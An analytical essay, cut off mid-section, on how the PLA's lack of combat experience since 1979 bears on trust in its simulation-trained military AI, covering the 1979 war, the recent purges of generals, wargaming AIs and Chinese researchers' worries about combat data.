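# The PLA's lack of combat experience since 1979 and trust in military AI

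## What the Chinese military has and has not fought since 1979

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party, comprises all of China's military services and last fought a major war in February and March 1979, against Vietnam. It is now buying and building artificial intelligence for training, targeting and command, which raises the question of how its lack of war experience affects how far anyone, including its own commanders, can trust these systems. Some analysts think that a force without recent wars has the most to gain from AI trained in simulation. Others answer that nobody can check such AI without records of real fighting. A third view is that inexperience matters less than people often say.

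All of these positions start from the PLA's record since 1979. The usual summary, "no combat since 1979", is slightly wrong.

### The 1979 war with Vietnam

China invaded northern Vietnam on 17 February 1979 and had withdrawn by 16 March. Its leaders said they meant to "teach Vietnam a lesson". Vietnam had allied with the Soviet Union, clashed with China along the border and invaded Cambodia, whose government was a client of Beijing. Several historians think China also wanted to draw Vietnamese troops away from Cambodia. Deng Xiaoping, the vice-premier who made the decision, wanted a short war. The Central Military Commission (CMC), the party body that commands the PLA, told its generals to stay within 50 kilometers of the border and finish in two weeks.

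Much of what outsiders know about the PLA's performance in the war comes from the historian Xiaoming Zhang's *China's 1979 War with Vietnam* (2005), which draws on internal PLA documents and generals' memoirs. Zhang concedes that an account from Chinese sources alone is one-sided. More than 300,000 Chinese troops took part. The planners thought they outnumbered the defenders by eight to one, but they had not counted the Vietnamese militia. There were 40,000 to 50,000 militia around the town of Cao Bang alone, which brought the ratio down to about two to one. The PLA's maps dated from 1965 and were copied from a 1938 French edition, and units often got lost. Two divisions sent to encircle Cao Bang failed to arrive within the planned 24 hours, so Xu Shiyou, the general in charge of the eastern front, held back the attack on the town. His staff did not realize until about 23 February that a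 small Vietnamese force was holding it.

The arms also coordinated poorly. Infantrymen who had never trained with tanks rode into battle tied to them with ropes, and could not get off when the enemy opened fire. Tank units took 87 percent of their total combat damage in the first four days. The air force flew 8,500 patrol sorties, but the General Staff refused the front's requests for air strikes because Beijing feared a wider war. Some junior officers could barely read a map and waited for instructions from their superiors.

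The army that made these mistakes also lacked recent combat experience. Xiaoming Zhang points out in *Deng Xiaoping's Long War* (2015) that it had not fought a major war in almost thirty years, and that no officer at or below battalion level had ever been in combat. The present gap, at 47 years, is longer. But inexperience was only one cause of the mistakes. The Cultural Revolution had wrecked the PLA's morale, many of the soldiers were new recruits who had spent their service on farm work, and the hurried training before the invasion consisted largely of shooting and throwing grenades. These weaknesses slowed the PLA and led to the loss of a great many men, but it took the towns it set out to take, and China's leaders considered the war a strategic success.

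The number of Chinese casualties in the 1979 war with Vietnam is still unclear. China at first acknowledged 20,000 killed and wounded. Chinese sources that became available later put the figures at 6,900 dead and some 15,000 injured, according to Xiaoming Zhang, while Western scholars have tended toward 25,000 dead and 37,000 wounded. The Hoover Institution puts the dead at roughly 30,000 on each side. Two sources use the figure of 26,000 differently. The National Interest's *How The 1979 China-Vietnam War Forever Reshaped Asia* (2020) gives about 26,000 Chinese killed, whereas Far Outliers' *What the PLA Learned in Vietnam, 1979* (2009), a book extract on a blog, gives 26,000 as all Chinese casualties in the first nineteen days. Estimates of the dead therefore differ by a factor of more than four, which makes the war hard to use as a source of data.

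### Border battles, a reef and a brawl

Fighting with Vietnam continued for most of the next decade. Xiaoming Zhang lists at least six major border clashes, in July 1980, May 1981, April 1983, April to July 1984, June 1985 and the winter of 1986 to 1987. In 1981 the two sides fought for a month at Fakashan, a border hill. In 1984 PLA troops assaulted two Vietnamese-held mountains at Vi Xuyen. The National Interest notes that this was the last time Chinese tanks saw combat. The PLA then rotated units from other parts of China through that front, partly to give them combat experience.

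The PLA last exchanged deadly fire with another state's forces on 14 March 1988, when Chinese warships fired on Vietnamese troops and transports at Johnson South Reef in the Spratly Islands and 64 Vietnamese died. China and Vietnam normalized relations in 1991.

Since then, the Chinese military has faced danger at times but has not fought a war. Chinese troops have served in United Nations peacekeeping missions since 1990, and some died in attacks in Mali and South Sudan in 2016. The navy has escorted merchant ships past Somali pirates since the end of 2008, giving its crews long practice in operating far from home. In June 2020, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with clubs, stones and fists in the Galwan Valley, on their disputed Himalayan border. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four deaths of its own.

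The PLA has fought no major war since 1979, but its last combat came about nine years later, so "no combat since 1979" is wrong. *China military*, Minnie Chan's report for the South China Morning Post, more accurately dates the PLA's last real combat to the 1980s. None of the fighting after 1979 involved the PLA's services working together on a large scale or resembled a blockade or invasion of Taiwan, which would combine ships, aircraft, missiles and electronic jamming.

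### What a war leaves behind

War gives a military data, doctrine and experienced commanders, and an AI system needs each for a different purpose. People who discuss the PLA's missing "experience" usually treat these as one thing.

Combat data are records from real fighting, such as sensor readings, decisions, losses and outcomes, that can train or test an AI. A program that picks out targets needs pictures and radar returns of enemy equipment, ideally taken while the enemy is hiding it. A program that forecasts losses or supplies needs records of what units lost and used. The 1979 war produced some of these records. For example, the invading force used an average of about 700 tons of ammunition and 700 tons of fuel a day. But these figures come from infantry and artillery fighting in roadless hills, and would help very little in forecasting how many missiles a fleet will fire in a week.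 Even an AI that learns without combat data needs some later, so that people can compare its behavior with reality.

Doctrine is a force's settled idea of how to fight. AI developers depend on it when they build a simulated war to train a system, because they have to specify how units move, what the enemy is likely to do and what counts as winning. Where no enemy has tested the doctrine, those specifications are guesses. The PLA partly makes up for this by studying other countries' wars. *Gaining Victory in Systems Warfare* (Cozad, Engstrom and colleagues, 2023), a study for the American research organization RAND, describes how the PLA has produced intensive studies of foreign conflicts since at least the mid-1990s and uses them to set its strategy, training and research. But a study of an American campaign can show only that a method worked for American units against a particular enemy,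 not whether Chinese units could carry it out.

Of the things combat experience provides, commanders who have made decisions under fire matter least for training software, but they matter when someone has to use it. An officer must choose what to ask the system, notice when its answer makes no sense and decide whether to act on it. The 1979 war suggests that this kind of judgment is hard to pass on. The PLA sent senior veterans to help lower-level units, but Xiaoming Zhang reports that junior officers still failed to make independent judgments at critical moments.

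### Peace disease and the "Five Incapables"

The PLA uses the phrase "peace disease" (*heping bing*) to describe the slack and unrealistic habits of a force long at peace. These include scripted exercises, units that avoid difficult training for fear of accidents, and officers who focus on inspections rather than the enemy. Chinese military newspapers use the phrase as a criticism, usually while demanding more realistic training.

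Other slogans are aimed at commanders. Cozad and colleagues explain two of them. The "Two Incompatibles" hold that the PLA's capabilities do not meet the requirements of modern war, or of modern operations short of war. The "Five Incapables" concern operational commanders, many of whom, in the PLA's own judgment, cannot:

- make accurate judgments about a situation;
- understand what their superiors intend;
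- make operational decisions;
- deploy their troops;
- deal with the unexpected.

This list is close to a specification for decision-support software, which assesses a situation and proposes or ranks options for a human commander. The similarity helps explain why such software appeals to the PLA in particular.

Cozad and colleagues call the slogans reliable bellwethers because the PLA repeats them at every level, from Xi Jinping's speeches down to teaching materials, but they did not independently assess whether the criticisms are true. The slogans are good evidence of what the leadership regards as a problem and allows officers to admit. They don't show how many commanders fall short or whether that share is shrinking. The party also has a motive to keep the criticism going, since it justifies pressure on the officer corps. Whether units report their own training honestly is a separate and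 harder problem.

### The generals who had seen war

By the start of 2026, very few people at the top of the PLA had combat experience. On 24 January, China's defense ministry announced investigations of two of them: Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department, which plans joint operations. According to published biographies, Zhang fought in Vietnam in 1979 and again on the border in 1984, and Liu served on the same border a couple of years later.

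Their fall took most of the year. On 28 August China removed both men from the state CMC, the government counterpart of the party commission (AsiaOne, *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body*, 2026). On 21 September the party leadership expelled them. The official charges were that they had formed cliques, been disloyal to the party and taken huge bribes in return for promotions (Xinhua, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military*, 2026). Xinhua, the state news agency, released no evidence with the charges, so outsiders cannot tell how far the real reason was corruption, politics or poor performance.

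The CMC had seven members after the 2022 party congress and now has two. At the end of October the party promoted General Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, and ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026), an Associated Press report, described him as the commission's only member besides Xi. Zhang Shengmin has made his career in discipline and personnel work as a political commissar, an officer responsible for party control inside the military.

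Analysts often say that the CMC has lost its last "operational" leader. In *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, a collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Bonny Lin uses "operational" to describe officers who rise through command and training posts rather than as commissars. An officer can spend forty years in such posts without seeing combat. The removal of Zhang Youxia and Liu stands out because they had both operational careers and combat experience.

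The loss of combat memory is easy to exaggerate. The two men had seen ground fighting in the hills four decades ago, well below the level at which they later commanded. The rest of their generation would soon have aged out anyway, since an officer who was 25 in 1979 is now over 70. The wider purge may have done the PLA more practical harm, because it removed people who knew how to run large peacetime operations. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, count 36 generals and lieutenant generals whom the party has officially purged since 2022 and another 65 who are missing or may have been purged. In February 2026, only 11 of 52 key posts had a regular holder, and acting officers filled 23 more. The count of missing officers is based on absences from meetings they should have attended, so it may be partly wrong.

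Xi has since begun to fill the vacant posts. The Star's *China's new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) reported in November that insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing had revealed new heads for theater commands, the regional headquarters that would run a war. Joel Wuthnow, a China specialist at the US National Defense University who also writes in the CSIS collection, expects the new generation to be better educated, more comfortable with technology and more experienced in operations than the old one. For most of these officers, that experience must come from exercises, patrols and peacekeeping.

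### Intelligentization, simulation and two kinds of checking

These officers will inherit a program to build AI and related technologies into the armed forces, which the PLA officially calls "intelligentization" (*zhinenghua*). In Chinese military writing, it follows mechanization, the era of engines and armor, and "informatization", the era of computers and networks. Cozad and colleagues say the PLA sees current war as one in which networked forces seek to dominate through information, with growing help from automation and AI.

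Xi used the term in his report to the party congress of October 2017, a speech that sets policy for five years. The Chinese text calls on the PLA to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization" (*jiakuai junshi zhinenghua fazhan*). Sources disagree about whether he used the term, probably because the official English version has "intelligent military" here instead.

Military AI can learn from records of real battles or from simulated ones. Simulation-trained AI learns wholly or mainly from simulated battles. Developers build a computer model of a war, and the program fights in it many thousands of times, adjusting its choices according to the results. In self-play, a common form of this training, the program's opponent is a copy of itself, so the opponent improves as the program does. This training requires no records from real wars, but it does require a model of war that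 is good enough to learn from. Engineers check such models in two ways.

Verification means checking that a model or program does what its designers specified, while validation means checking that it matches the real world well enough for its intended use. Suppose that before the 1979 invasion the PLA's planners had run a computer model of the attack on Cao Bang using their own estimates: eight attackers for each defender, roads as shown on the old French map, and two divisions in place within 24 hours. Programmers could have verified the model completely by checking each formula and confirming that the software moved every unit as the plan laid down. The model would still have failed validation, because it left out the militia and had the terrain wrong. Better intelligence might have caught some of these errors beforehand, but the planners discovered them by invading.

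A military normally verifies and validates a system during test and evaluation, the trials it uses to decide whether the system works and may enter service. An army can do verification in peacetime because it needs only the program and its specification. But validation involves comparing the program with something real, and the PLA's own most recent example of large-scale war is the 1979 campaign.

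## The case that simulation-trained AI can make up for missing experience

The PLA has no recent war to learn from, and some of its writers suggest that an AI may not need one. They point to two programs that play the board game Go. The London company DeepMind built AlphaGo, which defeated several of the world's best players between 2015 and 2017. It then built AlphaZero, which became stronger than AlphaGo without studying any human games. By the same reasoning, an AI could learn to predict future wars without studying past ones.

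Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, found this argument in PLA Daily, the CMC's official newspaper. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) surveys every article on military theory that the newspaper published in 2023, about 370 in total. Of these, 132 referred to military AI. Forty discussed its use in decision-making, compared with 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on propaganda and psychological influence, and 10 on building a picture of the battlefield.

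These counts measure how much attention the institution gives to AI in command, not how many of the writers accept the AlphaZero argument, which was one of several. In many of the articles on decision-making, the case for AI was simply that it would help commanders decide faster.

### How AlphaZero learned without human games

AlphaGo learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. AlphaZero started with only the rules, so its first moves were random. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, using a neural network (a program whose internal settings change with training) to estimate how likely each position was to lead to a win. After the games, the training software adjusted those settings to bring the network's estimates closer to the actual results and its choice of moves closer to those the search had favored. The improved network then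 played the next round of games against itself.

The PLA writers compare combat data to the records of human games used to train AlphaGo, but AlphaZero was trained without such records. If a military AI can likewise be trained without combat data, countries that have fought more recently have no advantage in training one over the PLA, which has gone 47 years without a major war.

A supporter of this view can add that a war is hard to learn from because it happens only once. Nobody can rerun China's 1979 invasion of Vietnam to see whether Cao Bang would have fallen sooner if Xu Shiyou had not held back the attack. In a simulator, the PLA could fight that battle ten thousand times, changing one decision at a time. Militaries with more experience have a milder version of the same problem, because each war has its own enemy, terrain and weapons, and no two great powers' navies have fought each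 other since 1945.

PLA writers also doubt that past combat experience will keep its value. Takagi traces much of their optimism to a saying that first-class armies design wars while second-class armies respond to them. They expect AI to control unmanned weapons, find weaknesses that people overlook and use tactics that defy common sense. One of their comparisons is with early 20th-century London, where manure from 300,000 horses was a major social problem until cars replaced the horses. If AI changes war as thoroughly, the PLA's lack of experience in earlier wars will matter little.

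That is a forecast, and it rests mostly on analogies. Takagi offers two from military history that point in opposite directions. In the 1920s, the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet and others argued that bombing cities could win a war on its own, but no country surrendered solely because of strategic bombing in the Second World War. Germany developed its theory of fast armored warfare in the same decade, when tanks were still primitive, and used it in 1940 to defeat France, which had more and better tanks. A military can therefore correctly anticipate a new kind of war, although Germany's planners had experience from the First World War to draw on.

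### From board games to wargames

AlphaGo's victories impressed the PLA before AlphaZero existed. Elsa Kania's *Command Confrontation* (2025) describes a debate inside the PLA after the 2016 match about how AI would affect command. Also in 2016, the CMC's Joint Staff Department called for AI in command decision-making. According to an earlier article by Kania, Chinese strategists concluded from AlphaGo's victories that a machine could devise better tactics than a person in a game that resembles a wargame.

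A wargame is a contest in which players command simulated forces under fixed rules. Taiwanese researcher 謝 (2021), in *從下棋到作戰* ("From Chess to Warfighting"), places it late in the series of games that AI researchers have worked on. They began with chess and Go, where players take turns and both see the whole board. They then moved to real-time strategy games, where players act at the same time and cannot see everything the opponent is doing. Computer wargames add realistic forces and terrain, and 謝 argues that an AI must be proven in them before it can contribute to real military decisions.

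Kania's earlier article for the Jamestown Foundation, *Learning Without Fighting* (2019), covers the PLA's first attempts at this stage. In September 2017 the Chinese Academy of Sciences entered a program called Prophet 1.0 in a contest at the PLA's National Defense University. It beat human teams seven games to one with no human help, and in December it beat top teams three to one. In April 2018 another program, Xiao Yi, reportedly won six games to two at an event organized by a Chinese rocket developer.

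Each result comes from only eight games. If Prophet had been evenly matched with the human teams, it would have won at least seven of eight games about 3.5 percent of the time, so the September result probably reflects real skill. Xiao Yi's result is weaker evidence, since an evenly matched program would win six or more of eight games about 14 percent of the time. Xiao Yi's opponents came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University, so the match is little evidence of how it would do against practiced commanders. The contests began with fairly simple land battles, and the organizers planned to move on to sea, air and cyber warfare.

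The programs have since become more capable, according to Kania and Ian Burns McCaslin, who studied several years of these contests for the Institute for the Study of War's *Learning Warfare from the Laboratory*. The PLA has also reportedly begun to move some of the programs from wargames toward operational use. Kania gives the example of War Skull, a decision-support system from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology.

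### The loop that is supposed to replace experience

Winning a wargame is only part of what PLA researchers want. They also hope that simulated battles will train their officers and that the officers' games will in turn improve the AI. Different researchers describe different parts of this process, which would work roughly as follows:

1. Engineers build a simulator with terrain, forces and rules, and use it to produce battles. Generative AI could make this much faster. Josh Baughman of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute found PLA writers who expect it to "quickly build combat simulation through simple human language descriptions", as he wrote in a study covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*.
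2. An AI learns from those battles, either by self-play or from the records of earlier games.
3. The AI then plays the enemy, which Chinese exercises call the blue force, against officers. A cleverer blue force gives them better practice, and it may also give the PLA a more realistic idea of how it would do against a strong opponent.
4. The software records the officers' decisions, including what they knew at the time and what happened next.
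5. Developers use these records to train the next version, which gives the officers a harder opponent.

*AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) argues that better simulation would train troops who lack warfighting experience and add to the training data for an eventual "command brain", an AI that helps to run a battle. Nouwens, a specialist on the Chinese military at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, considers that system a long way off. She lists a lack of trustworthy data among the obstacles, along with bias, unreliability, political risk and a shortage of talent.

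Officers who play against the AI may hesitate, bluff or make moves that it would never make in self-play, and the next version can learn from this behavior. But most of these officers have never fought a war, and the simulator calculates the results of their orders, including which ships sink and how many soldiers die. The loop therefore produces real records of how Chinese officers make decisions in a wargame, paired with simulated outcomes.

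Exercises with real troops bring the process somewhat closer to reality. Kania and McCaslin describe a cycle in which the PLA tests lessons from wargames in exercises and uses the results to design new wargames. The PLA also builds blue force units to imitate the United States and its allies, partly to cure peace disease.

Other countries' wars are another possible source of experience. PLA Daily writers imagine AI entering command in three phases. In the first, commanders preparing for battle would ask a language model about similar wars in history, and the model would then draw up reconnaissance, firing and operational plans. In the last, AI would dominate decisions from planning to combat. Defense One (2025) describes Tianji, a model from the Chinese company U-Tenet, which Chinese military commentators say can take in data from the war in Ukraine as it arrives. The company built its military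 AI on a database of more than a million documents and over 300 terabytes of imagery. The Ukraine data would help a program recognize equipment or drone tactics, but it comes from a land war between two other armies.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025) concludes that China has turned to AI as a "combat substitute" in direct response to its lack of war experience. This probably oversimplifies the motive. Kania does see the PLA tending to use AI to compensate for weaknesses it has diagnosed in itself, but its interest in AI also follows developments in technology and in the US military, and the PLA would want faster decisions anyway.

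### An opponent that learns and a commander made of software

The air force has tested one part of the loop, an AI opponent that improves as it fights. In June 2021, PLA Daily reported that Fang Guoyu, an experienced pilot who had won an air combat contest, fought an AI in a simulator and beat it at first. The program learned from the fights, which became harder, and in the end he could not defeat it. In *Chinese air force applying artificial intelligence to air combat training*, an article for the defense publisher Janes, Tate notes that the newspaper gave no details of the scenarios. The context suggested close-range dogfights, perhaps with cannon or short-range missiles.

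Dogfighting suits this kind of training because the fights are short, so a program can practice a great many of them, and each usually has a clear winner. Engineers can also measure in peacetime how an aircraft turns and climbs. The story covers only one pilot, and a military newspaper had an incentive to choose him. Still, it suggests that an AI can be a demanding opponent in a simulator, which is valuable for training whether or not the program could ever fly a real fighter in combat.

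The engineer Jia Chenxing and colleagues developed a "virtual commander", the PLA's best-known experiment with AI at the top of the command chain. *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, Chen's article in the South China Morning Post, brought it to wide attention. The program commands forces from all branches of the PLA in computer wargames. The researchers keep it inside a laboratory at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang, and only the CMC may order real forces into action.

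The PLA wants to test its plans for a conflict over Taiwan or in the South China Sea by simulating them many times. Each large simulation needs someone to respond when events depart from the plan, and senior commanders are too few and too busy to sit through hundreds of runs. The project's program stands in for them, so the researchers can run the experiments without any people.

*Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025) bases its design on the theory of natural decision-making, which holds that experienced people under time pressure rarely compare every option. They recognize a situation as similar to one they have met before and take the first solution that seems good enough. The virtual commander is meant to do the same by searching a memory of past situations. Casawi's *WORLD'S FIRST AI MILITARY COMMANDER DEVELOPED AND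 CONFINED IN A CHINESE LAB*, which reproduces more of the South China Morning Post story, adds that the researchers limited the size of this memory so that the program forgets things as a person would. They initially gave it the personality of a calm, seasoned strategist, which they can adjust.

This makes the virtual commander almost the opposite of AlphaZero, because it imitates a person who decides from experience, and somebody has to supply that experience. The researchers could fill its memory with historical campaigns, exercises or earlier simulations, but none of these would give it the judgment of a commander who has fought a modern war. The program makes up for commanders' limited time, but not for their lack of combat experience.

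There is also little published evidence of how well the virtual commander performs. In their abstract, Jia and colleagues define its role, set out a framework and describe models of its thinking and behavior. They call this a feasible solution but give no test results. The South China Morning Post's account of an AI "learning and growing fast" in endless virtual wars goes well beyond the abstract. The newspaper had already been challenged over its report on another paper from the same journal, *Command Control & Simulation*. In January 2024 it reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models, and shares in Baidu, the maker of one of them, fell 11.5 percent in a day. In *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, Pekingnology examined the paper and found no military AI and no experiment with the models. The virtual commander is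 a real research project, but it is safest to treat it as a design.

### Ten thousand scenarios in 48 seconds

A team under Professor Fu Yanfang at Xi'an Technological University built a system on a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to an October 2025 Reuters report republished by CTech, the researchers said it could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios, each with different terrain, forces and other variables, in 48 seconds. They said a conventional team of planners would have needed 48 hours.

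GMT8 Press' *Military simulation major breakthrough!* (2025), a summary of the university's own announcement, describes an AI that generates starting scenarios for simulations, meaning the environment, the deployment of forces and the sequence of events. Someone still has to run the battles and judge the results, although the word "assess" suggests that the system worked out who would win.

The arithmetic also supports this reading. Ten thousand scenarios in 48 seconds is more than 200 a second, a rate much more likely for a program that varies the details of a set-up than for one that simulates each battle. A team that worked through 10,000 scenarios in 48 hours without sleep would have about 17 seconds for each, so 48 hours is more likely the time a person needs to prepare one scenario, or a small set of them, by hand.

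Fast scenario generation would still be useful, because an AI that trains on only a few scenarios may learn tricks that work nowhere else. It would also let officers practice against situations they have not rehearsed, which is difficult in scripted exercises. But a large number of scenarios may not cover a wide range of conditions. If the system wrongly assumes that a certain radar works under jamming, all 10,000 scenarios will contain that mistake.

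Fu's team describes its work as a "closed loop" and has worked with companies on a new simulation system based on AFSIM, the name of a US Air Force simulation framework. It plans to add another loop that joins human experience and machine reasoning to "battlefield validation". The team has not yet done this validation, which would show whether its scenarios are realistic.

### Real and virtual forces in 2026

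In 2026, Chinese state media described several attempts to combine simulation with real equipment. The most detailed report, *用好AI为战斗力赋能，"虚拟战场"越来越接近实战* ("Making good use of AI: the 'virtual battlefield' gets closer and closer to real combat") (张, 李 and 毛, 2026), is about a brigade of the Rocket Force, the service that operates China's land-based missiles. The three PLA Daily reporters visited the brigade's training center in October.

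The brigade had already been practicing in a simulator and then checking the results in the field. Its soldiers often felt they were "playing a game", because the simulator had none of the tension of a battlefield, where a mistake or hesitation can be fatal. The brigade used AI to upgrade the system, which now copies the positions and actions of real troops and equipment into the virtual battlefield in real time. An "intelligent blue force" attacks them there with digital munitions.

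In the exercise that the reporters watched, an unidentified aircraft approached the brigade's position at an altitude of 1,000 meters. The commander ordered the troops onto first-degree combat duty, and real teams at a distant site deployed their equipment. The order to jam the aircraft came next, but the exercise directors announced that the jamming had failed. The aircraft, a drone, came within five kilometers, then three, then one, while a crew tracked it in their sights and the software corrected their aim for wind, humidity and the drone's movement.

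The upgrade also changed how the brigade scores its training. Evaluators used to rely partly on their impressions, but the new system measures how quickly each crew reacts and where coordination breaks down. This may be the most important improvement for the loop, since an AI can learn more from a record of reaction times than from an officer's opinion that a drill went well. PLA Daily's *用AI思维促进实战实训* (2026) ("Using AI thinking to advance realistic training") describes a similar system at an air force training center, where a fighter pilot receives detailed flight data and a tactical assessment immediately after finishing a difficult maneuver in virtual combat.

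The report on the Rocket Force brigade contains no figures from before and after the upgrade, such as reaction times or hit rates. The evidence that training has improved is what the brigade's officers told the reporters. The reporters were enthusiastic themselves, and one wrote in an accompanying comment that "training is fighting" had already become a reality on the AI-built battlefield. Soldiers had complained that the simulator didn't feel like war, and the upgrade seems to have helped with that, but this doesn't show that the drone behaved as an enemy's would. Soldiers who have never been in combat can tell a reporter that the training feels tense, but they can't compare it with real fighting.

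The air force has linked real and virtual aircraft so that pilots on the ground can fly simulated J-20, J-16 and J-10C fighters in the same mock battle as pilots in the air, according to *PLA Air Force pilots fly virtual fighters, join real-world counterparts in training* (Liang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. One pilot told state television that the link lets them be bolder in developing tactics. Zhang Junshe, a Chinese military commentator, told Liang that virtual flying saves fuel, reduces engine wear and lets pilots practice handling engine failures, heavy jamming and missile attacks without risking their lives.

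Zhang Junshe also thought that flight data from both kinds of aircraft could help develop AI pilots that learn from data instead of following programmed rules. AI-controlled virtual aircraft could then join the training. He was describing a possibility, not a program that the air force has announced. The advantage over a purely virtual wargame is that real aircraft supply measurements of how fighters and their pilots perform, which engineers can use to correct the simulator. The battle is still simulated, because neither side fires live missiles at the other.

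### What the argument assumes about the simulator

AlphaZero could learn without human games because its simulator was perfect. The rules of Go are the same in the computer as on the board, so a move that wins in training also wins in a real match. War has no such set of rules, so developers build a simulator from physics, weapons trials, other countries' wars and their own judgment, and the AI learns whatever wins in that simulator.

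One wrong number in a simulator can make a bad plan look reliable. Suppose an AI must hit each of ten ships at least once, and the simulator gives each anti-ship missile an 80 percent chance of hitting. The AI plans to fire three missiles at each ship. If each missile hits or misses independently, the plan succeeds 92 percent of the time in the simulator. If enemy jamming in a real war cuts the chance of a hit to 40 percent, the same plan succeeds less than 9 percent of the time. More self-play or games against officers would not reveal the error, because missiles in the simulator would still hit 80 percent of the time.

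An opponent can also create such errors on purpose. In *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」* ("On the transformation of PLA wargaming"), an article in a Taiwanese navy journal, 張 warns that Prophet and War Skull could work out where Taiwan has hidden its forces. 張 proposes contaminating the PLA's data and deceiving its AI, so that it learns to fight a different battle from the one it will face.

Kania points out that PLA experts know a real battlefield is far more complex and uncertain than a wargame. But the argument for simulation only requires a simulator in which the better plan usually wins, even if many of the details are wrong. In the missile example, firing five missiles at each ship is better than firing three whether the chance of a hit is 80 percent or 40 percent, so an AI that learned to fire more would be right. The simulator could still mislead a commander about whether the attack was likely to work.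 If it assumed a hit rate of 80 percent when the real rate was 40 percent, it would put the chance of success with five missiles per ship at more than 99 percent, when the real chance was about 45 percent.

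## The case that AI built without combat data cannot be trusted

In the missile example, the PLA could correct the simulator with a measured hit rate. It can measure how its missiles perform on a test range, but it has no records of how they perform in a war against ships that jam them, launch decoys and shoot back. Some Chinese defense researchers worry about gaps of this kind. A good system and a bad one may score equally well in a simulator and in exercises. If only fighting would reveal the difference, the PLA has no grounds for trusting either before a war. Their argument therefore holds even if an AI trained in simulation would work well in combat.

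### What Chinese researchers wrote from 2020 to 2022

The fullest account of these worries is *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Bresnick searched a database of Chinese journals for articles from 2020 to 2022 that paired AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". Of the results, 130 were relevant to military AI, and 59 of those discussed barriers to developing or using it.

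PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59 articles, and engineers or researchers in the defense industry wrote 16. Academics at civilian universities wrote another 12. Most of the remaining 11 gave no affiliation. More than three-quarters of the articles appeared in journals that belong to the PLA, the defense industry or another part of the Chinese state.

Bresnick thinks it unlikely that the authors deliberately misrepresented the technology, because they were writing for other Chinese specialists. But many of them worked outside the PLA and probably had little access to secret systems, while those inside may not have known about the latest work or been allowed to discuss it. Authors may also have censored themselves, and the state may have removed whole articles. Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick treated a recommendation to develop a technology as evidence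 that the PLA needed to make progress on it. This is a sensible way to read censored writing, although some recommendations may have been routine wish lists. Bresnick makes no claim about how much influence the authors have.

The study's search terms cover weapons and nuclear strategy more than wargaming and command, so it may underrepresent the researchers who build simulators. Almost all of the articles also predate the release of ChatGPT in late November 2022. They record what Chinese specialists thought in those three years, before language models changed most people's idea of what AI could do.

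Some of the findings rest on very few articles. Bresnick writes that Chinese scholars worry about the lack of combat data, but cites only one paper for this, published by Li Boxia and three colleagues in March 2022. The same paper is the only source for the complaint that battle data are hard to label, and one of two sources for the complaint that exercises are too mild. The warning that models trained on limited data generalize poorly comes from a 2020 article by Zeng Zilin about the US military's AI program. Because of this thin sourcing, the study cannot show how common the worry is. The argument itself is not weakened, since nobody disputes that China lacks records from a recent war. More general doubts about whether AI is reliable or can explain its answers appear in many more of the articles.

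### How the data fall short

Training a program on examples adjusts it until its answers fit them, but does not correct its behavior in situations the examples leave out. Li and colleagues are concerned that after four decades without a war, China lacks the combat data it needs to train intelligent weapons. If a weapon's training data includes no real case of an enemy warship hiding among merchant ships, the weapon has to extrapolate from other examples to choose a target in that situation. The choice may be correct, but its developers have no record to check it against.

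Exercises are the obvious substitute for combat, but the researchers complain that they lack its scale and intensity, so a system may behave differently in war. Suppose a program correctly identifies 95 percent of vehicles in the open but only 50 percent of those under camouflage. It will be right just over 90 percent of the time in an exercise where nine in ten vehicles stand in the open, but less than 55 percent of the time against an enemy who camouflages nine in ten.

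Researchers say that a model generalizes poorly from a narrow sample. Developers who expect camouflage can stage an exercise with more of it, but they cannot stage a tactic that nobody on their side has thought of, and a real enemy has every reason to look for one.

The PLA also fails to use some of the data it has. Qian Guixin and Sheng Da of the Dalian Naval Academy wrote in a 2020 article about naval gunnery that units kept some military data on paper and seldom digitized it. This introduces errors and prevents the rest of the military from training systems on it. Other authors complain that the PLA keeps poor track of its data, and that its services and weapon systems have trouble sharing it. A program meant to coordinate ships and aircraft needs both sides' records of the same event. If the navy and air force store their records in different formats, or never exchange them, the program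 can learn from only part of what happened. Sharing also creates larger stores of data, which several authors point out are harder to protect from an enemy who wants to alter them.

Even a war would not automatically produce good training data. Developers usually have to label each record with the correct answer before a program can learn from it, and Li and colleagues argue that the complexity of battle, the fog of war and enemy deception make it hard to assign reliable labels. For example, a radar that goes silent after a missile strike may have been destroyed, or its crew may have switched it off. A log kept at Xu Shiyou's headquarters in 1979 would have contained the wrong enemy strength at Cao Bang for nearly a week.

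Militaries that have fought recently have the same labeling problem, so it is a weaker argument against Chinese AI in particular. But they can sometimes correct their records afterward by inspecting wreckage, questioning prisoners or reading captured documents. In a legal article, Zhang Guyue (2021) doubts that data can ever give AI weapons combat experience or a full understanding of future battles. If Zhang is right, that counts against every country's military AI, including systems trained on data from real wars.

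Some of the researchers also complain of too much data, because modern sensors and weapons produce more information, in more formats, than the PLA can process in real time. The PLA can still be short of training data, since a coastal radar may record ships every day for years without recording an attack.

### Why the researchers doubt that tests can settle it

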